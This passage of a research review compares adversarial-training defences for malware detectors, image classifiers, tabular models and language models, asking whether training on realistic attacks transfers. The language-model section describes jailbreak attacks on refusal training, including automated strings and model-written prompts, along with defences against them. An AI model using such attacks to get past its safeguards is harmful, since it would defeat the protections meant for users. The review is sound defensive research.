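If AIMED's typical changes really were many times the distance to the nearest harmless file, a larger PGD budget would create the conflict described earlier, because the allowed set would include harmless files. The team suggests instead using a few realistic examples to guide an attack that needs little compute towards changes of similar direction and size. An experiment to test the role of realism itself would have to match unrealistic and realistic changes in direction and size, and vary only whether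 the result was a working program.

PGD had another disadvantage in the malware experiment. A random forest has no gradients, so the team ran PGD against a separate neural network and used the results to retrain the forest. Some of these examples may never have fooled the forest. In the botnet experiment, the team ran PGD against the network they were training and produced new examples throughout. The difference between the two domains could therefore be due to the model or the training method as well as the attacks. In the 2025 post *From Testing to Defenses*, Dyrmishi accepts that the findings may not extend to other models, training methods or feature sets, because the study used only one of each per domain.

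### What AIMED training protects against

The malware study tested the AIMED-trained forest only against AIMED. Since AIMED changed the same 266 features in every example, the forest may have learned to recognise those changes instead of becoming harder to fool in general. Grosse and colleagues' detector had a similar weakness, missing most JSMA examples after training only on the gradient-sign attack. Training on working malware does not guarantee wider protection either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training on MalGuise, an attack that edits real programs, gave no protection against PGD.

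The strength of the 95.24% figure as evidence also depends on whether the team ran AIMED again after retraining. If they reused files made to fool the original forest, the figure measures how well the retrained forest handles old attacks. An attacker who could query the retrained forest might find other variants that it accepts.

For text, the study states that the team evaluated TextFooler and PWWS on each trained model. For botnets, it describes a longer FENCE attack for evaluation, with 100 steps instead of the five used in training, which suggests that the team attacked each network anew. For malware, the study gives the number of test files as 1,069 "for the clean model", which implies a separate selection for each model, but it doesn't state that AIMED attacked each one anew. That would have been practical, since attacking 1,069 files at 45 seconds each takes about 13 hours per model.

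The answer matters mainly for the model trained on AIMED. If the team reused old files, a fresh attack could bring that model's robust accuracy well below 95.24%. A fresh attack on the forests trained on unrealistic examples would probably do at least as much damage as the old files, so the finding that this training gave almost no protection would still stand.

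## Transfer of defences in malware, physical objects, tables and language models

Unlike the AIMED study, several studies tested hardened malware detectors against attacks they had not been trained on. In one of these, training on real files protected a detector against a narrower range of attacks than training on feature lists that match no file.

### Changed pixels and rewritten programs

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attack a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image before classifying it. Malware changes quickly, so the detector retrains every month on 500 newly labelled programs and an older collection. The team ran five tests, each using one month's detector on the following month's malware.

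The two attacks, PGD and MalGuise, work very differently. PGD shifts every pixel of the image by up to 2 or 8 levels out of 255, without ensuring that the result corresponds to a program. MalGuise edits the program itself by redirecting some of its function calls through a new section of the file, which contains inert instructions and then returns to the normal flow. A tree search guided by the detector's confidence score chooses which calls to redirect.

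Without any defence, PGD always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time. Training on PGD examples with a budget of 2/255 cut the success of PGD at that budget to as little as 3.2%. The table gives the other main results, averaged over the five months and three false-alarm rates between 0.5% and 2%. Its PGD rows are for the version that altered both the old and the new training files:

| Training | Success of PGD, 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected |
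|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Protection did not transfer in either direction. PGD evaded both detectors trained on MalGuise files every time, at both budgets. MalGuise evaded the six PGD-trained versions 10.2% to 15.0% of the time. Those rates varied by 7 to 14 percentage points from month to month, so none of the six is clearly better or worse than the undefended detector.

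For a defender who scans files, only the failure of PGD training against MalGuise matters, because nobody can submit an altered image in place of a program. This is also the weaker half of the evidence, because MalGuise succeeded so rarely without the defence that even a useful defence could have lowered its success rate by only a few percentage points. Repeating the cross-test on MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, would be more informative, because Li and colleagues found that MalGuise succeeded against it more than 90% of the time.

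They explain the lack of transfer by the shape of the changes. PGD spreads small changes over the whole image, while MalGuise makes changes in a few places. Size probably matters too. On Intel processors, the standard instruction that does nothing is a byte with the value 144. If the image has one pixel per byte, writing that instruction over a zero changes the pixel by 18 times the larger PGD budget of 8/255. The table also shows an effect of size when the kind of change stays the same, since a detector trained on PGD at 2/255 resisted that attack well but failed about three times in four at 8/255.

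Adding MalGuise versions of the old files to the training data gave MalGuise its lowest success rate, 3.2%, but the detector then missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Each monthly update also took 18.4 hours, compared with 0.76 hours when only the new files were altered.

### PDF files and the features that malware needs

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples did much better in an older study of malicious PDF files. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested four detectors. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, record which objects a PDF contains and how they are linked. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses features drawn from the file's metadata and keywords. One version keeps each feature's numerical value, while the other records only whether the value is zero.

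Their main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF, then runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. The unrealistic attack changes only the list of features. Starting from a malicious file's features $x_M$, it looks for a list $x$ that minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \|x - x_M\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the detector's score for malice and $\lambda$ sets the price of a larger change. The team alternated between attacking each detector and retraining it on the results. They then ran EvadeML against the retrained detector, starting from 100 malicious files that it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of those files on which EvadeML failed:

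| Detector | No adversarial training | Feature lists | Feature lists, essential features fixed | EvadeML files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2 | 100 | Not tested | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

Training on feature lists gave 58% of the improvement that training on EvadeML files gave for SL2013, and 71% for Hidost. For the numerical version of PDFRate, training on feature lists worked slightly better than training on the EvadeML files. The same attack can therefore be a good or a poor substitute for real files, depending on what the detector measures.

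For the fourth column, Tong and colleagues changed the unrealistic attack slightly so that it could not alter "conserved" features. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would stop the malware from working, as with the object that runs a script when someone opens the file. They found 8 such features among SL2013's 6,087 and 7 among Hidost's 961. The resulting lists still did not correspond to actual PDFs, but training on them gave 89% of the improvement for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost.

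This result is surprising at first because fixing some features shrinks the set of training examples, and the set argument gives no reason why a smaller set should protect better. The likely explanation is the same conflict between labels that an overly large budget creates. An attack that can switch off the script can reach the features of a harmless PDF, and fixing the script removes many of these contradictory examples. This fits the results on ordinary files, where training on unrestricted feature lists made SL2013 and Hidost worse at finding malware at low false alarm rates, and fixing the essential features recovered much of the loss.

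Choosing features by expert judgement or ordinary statistics can miss the right ones. With only the JavaScript-related features fixed, as an expert might choose, SL2013 withstood every EvadeML attack but Hidost withstood only 53%. A linear model limited to the eight most useful features for SL2013 included only three of the conserved features, because a feature can be essential to malware and also common in harmless files.

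The most important results came from attacks that none of the detectors had trained on. MalGAN, a neural network that adds features of harmless files to malicious ones, defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time but never defeated the detectors trained with the essential features fixed. Another attack replaced telltale names inside the PDF with equivalent codes that the feature extractor failed to recognise. The numerical PDFRate resisted this attack 30% of the time after training on EvadeML files, and every time after training on feature lists.

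EvadeML's files may have given narrower protection because EvadeML stops as soon as a variant gets past the detector. The feature-space attack keeps searching for the most harmless-looking feature list, from several random starting points, so it probably covers more of the ways to evade the detector. The study did not test this explanation separately. MalGAN's results also need some caution because the team altered features without building the PDFs, though they argue that adding the corresponding objects to a real file would be easy.

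### When every training example is a feasible edit

If stopping early explains EvadeML's narrow protection, a more thorough search through real edits should protect better. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison for Android malware. It separates the edits available to an attacker from the strategy for choosing among them. Papers often introduce new edits and a new strategy together, which makes it hard to tell which one made the attack stronger.

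REPLICANT and an older attack, APG, both copy pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Both used the same set of pieces, so their changes were equally feasible. REPLICANT develops its strategy through reinforcement learning, by trying sequences of edits and learning from which ones succeed. In the training experiments, both attacks had full access to the detector.

After training on REPLICANT's examples, the detector let through fewer than 17% of the attacks from either method. Training on APG's examples left it more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Both methods could make the same edits, so realism cannot explain the difference. REPLICANT's stronger search evidently found weaknesses that APG missed.

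The protection also weakened as the attacker gained pieces of code that the defender had not used in training. Training only on edits that are feasible today may therefore not prepare a detector for edits that become feasible later. Retraining a hardened detector on newly labelled apps restored its accuracy on recent malware but made it easier to evade. McFadden and colleagues report that a version of this retraining designed to preserve robustness avoided this problem.

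In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, such as which files it opened. Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning to alter these reports only in ways that an attacker could bring about by editing the program. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

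The near-perfect score applies to the changes that AutoRobust can make. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that adversarial training can make a model less robust to attacks it was not trained on. They conclude that malware detectors should train on the full range of feasible changes, and possibly on nothing else. Training on the full range fits the results from PDFs and Android apps, but training on nothing else is harder to reconcile with the PDF study, where impossible feature lists gave the broadest protection.

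In experiments on Android detectors, Bostani and colleagues also found that feasible training examples improved robustness only under some conditions. The type of model, the features and the ratio of adversarial to clean examples all mattered. They recommend measuring how much training improves a detector, not only its final robustness. For example, the version of PDFRate in the last row of the PDF table withstood EvadeML every time without any adversarial training, so its perfect score after training is not evidence that the training helped.

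### Training on malware that does not exist

In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) creates new training examples from harmless files instead of altering the features of existing malware. He takes MalConv's internal representations of these files and moves them towards the representations of a particular malware family. The resulting examples match no real program. He used this method for families with only five known samples, too few to train on.

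Fifty such examples per family were enough, and using 500 made little difference. Across 570 test files, detection rose from 89% to 98%. The retrained detectors also caught 96% (1,886 of 1,961) of the files that Rullo had altered to fool the original MalConv. He used 11 attack methods that edit program files, but did not run the altered files to check that they still worked.

The 96% was measured on attacks that targeted the detector before it was retrained, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would resist an adaptive attacker. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, found that programs altered to evade one detector were generally much less effective against others. Those detectors had very different designs, whereas Rullo changed only the last part of MalConv, so his attacks should have transferred more easily.

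The retrained detectors also raised false alarms on 1% to 8% of harmless files, up from less than 1% before retraining. Some of the gain could therefore come from labelling more files as malicious overall. Lowering the original detector's threshold until it raised as many false alarms, then comparing the detectors again, would show how much of the gain remained.

Rullo also retrained MalConv on the altered programs themselves. This worked about as well for most families, but producing examples with all 11 attacks took about 655 minutes per family, compared with roughly six minutes for Phantomware. More examples did not always help. For one family, the detector caught all ten test files after training on five examples from one attack, but only four after training on 49 examples from another. The five examples were more spread out and lay further from the original malware.

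### Rules about what an attacker can add

A defender can also avoid adversarial examples altogether by using only features that an attacker cannot reduce. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) sets out two conditions. Suppose an attacker's edits turn program $P$ into $P'$, and let $\phi$ be the list of features and $f$ the malice score. If no edit can lower any feature, and raising a feature never lowers the score, then

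$$f(\phi(P')) \ge f(\phi(P))$$

Therefore, if the detector classifies a program as malicious, an attacker cannot change that classification by adding content. The guarantee has no perturbation budget, so it holds even for heavily bloated files.

The guarantee depends on the choice of features. If 20 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 other bytes leaves the count at 20 but cuts the proportion from 20% to 10%, so a detector can rely on the count but not on the proportion. Swapping one function for an equivalent one can lower the first function's count, but the total for both stays the same. The paper's second method, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks, so it protects only against the kinds of edit in those examples. The guaranteed version uses just 40 features, and it fails if an attacker finds a way to remove something that the defender thought was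 permanent.

### Stickers and eyeglass frames

Physical attacks on image classifiers can also differ in size and shape from the small changes to every pixel that a defence was trained on. A black sticker on a white part of a road sign changes some pixels by the full 255 levels, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) tested defences against patterned eyeglass frames designed to fool face recognition and stickers designed to fool road-sign recognition. PGD training gave very limited protection, as did randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

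They then trained the models on a different artificial attack, which places a rectangle where it does the most harm and fills it with pixel values that raise the loss. Although this training did not include frames or stickers, it made the models highly robust to both, because the rectangle, like a real attack, makes large changes in one small area.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, also found that training classifiers on patches made them much more robust to patches, without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. Neither result guarantees protection against a larger object or one that covers several separate areas.

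### Tables and their rules

Tabular data should be well suited to isolating the effect of realism, because a program can check exactly which examples break the rules. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests more than 200 models on data from finance, healthcare and security, using the constrained adaptive attack. Such a benchmark shows which trained models withstand valid attacks. To learn whether the rules matter during training, an evaluator also needs pairs of models that differ only in whether their training examples obeyed the rules.

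The results so far differ on whether following the rules matters. Training on PGD records that broke every rule protected the botnet detectors completely against FENCE, and adding rules to MoEvA2's search made no difference to the Windows malware detector. In the PDF study, however, one kind of rule made a large difference. These rules have different effects. Requiring an average to equal a total divided by a count removes impossible records, but training on many of the remaining ones may still change the model in the same way. Keeping an essential feature unchanged stops the attack from turning malware into something harmless, so the training labels stay correct.

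### Language models and changes that match no text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The model has one embedding for each token in its vocabulary, so an attacker who can only type text must choose from a fixed set of embeddings. Finding harmful text this way takes a long search. A defender with access to the model can instead use gradients to shift the embeddings directly to points that correspond to no token.

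In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests even after such shifts. They tested the models with text attacks, including strings found by automated search and readable prompts written by another language model. The attacks succeeded much less often than before, although the training had included no adversarial text.

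The set argument does not fully explain this, because adding a paragraph to a request makes the text longer, and small shifts to the existing embeddings cannot do that. The training may have taught the models to recognise a harmful request from a wider range of internal signals, but the attack results alone cannot confirm this.

In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues (2025) count a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds on it. By this stricter measure, earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests. Training on a mixture of rewritten text and shifted embeddings brought this below 20%, with about as much computation as training on embeddings alone. A few realistic text examples therefore seem to cover weaknesses that shifted embeddings miss.

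Attacks on a language model can also fail because the model refuses too many requests. A fair comparison must therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, for the same reason that a malware study needs a false-alarm rate.

### Overlap and realism as predictors

Across these domains, training on the kind of change the attacker makes predicts transfer better than training on realistic examples does. Training on EvadeML's working PDFs gave poor protection against MalGAN, and training on APG's feasible edits gave poor protection against REPLICANT. Training on rectangles of noise, however, protected face recognition against eyeglass frames. The Android study by Bostani and colleagues gives more direct support, because it counts how often training and a realistic attack each change a given feature. They conclude that robustness depends mainly on whether the two change the same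 features, and less on how smooth the model's decision boundary is.

However, most of the other studies did not measure overlap. Without that measurement, it is easy to conclude that two attacks were similar just because the defence transferred. Where Dyrmishi and colleagues did measure direction and size, these did not explain why a defence based on misspellings protected so poorly against synonyms.

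An average may be the wrong measure when an attacker can choose which change to make. Suppose nine in ten realistic changes point in exactly the same direction as the training examples and the tenth is at right angles to them. The average cosine similarity is 0.9, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can use it every time. A better measure would use the realistic change furthest from anything in the training data. Finding that change requires a strong realistic attack, so a defender who trains on easily generated examples still needs some that are harder to produce to test the result.

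Realism may still matter in ways that these comparisons miss. Feasible examples helped the Android detectors stay accurate on ordinary apps, and holding a few essential features fixed helped the PDF detectors stay accurate on ordinary files. The language-model results are the hardest to interpret, because shifted embeddings and rewritten text have no obvious common scale for comparing their direction or size.
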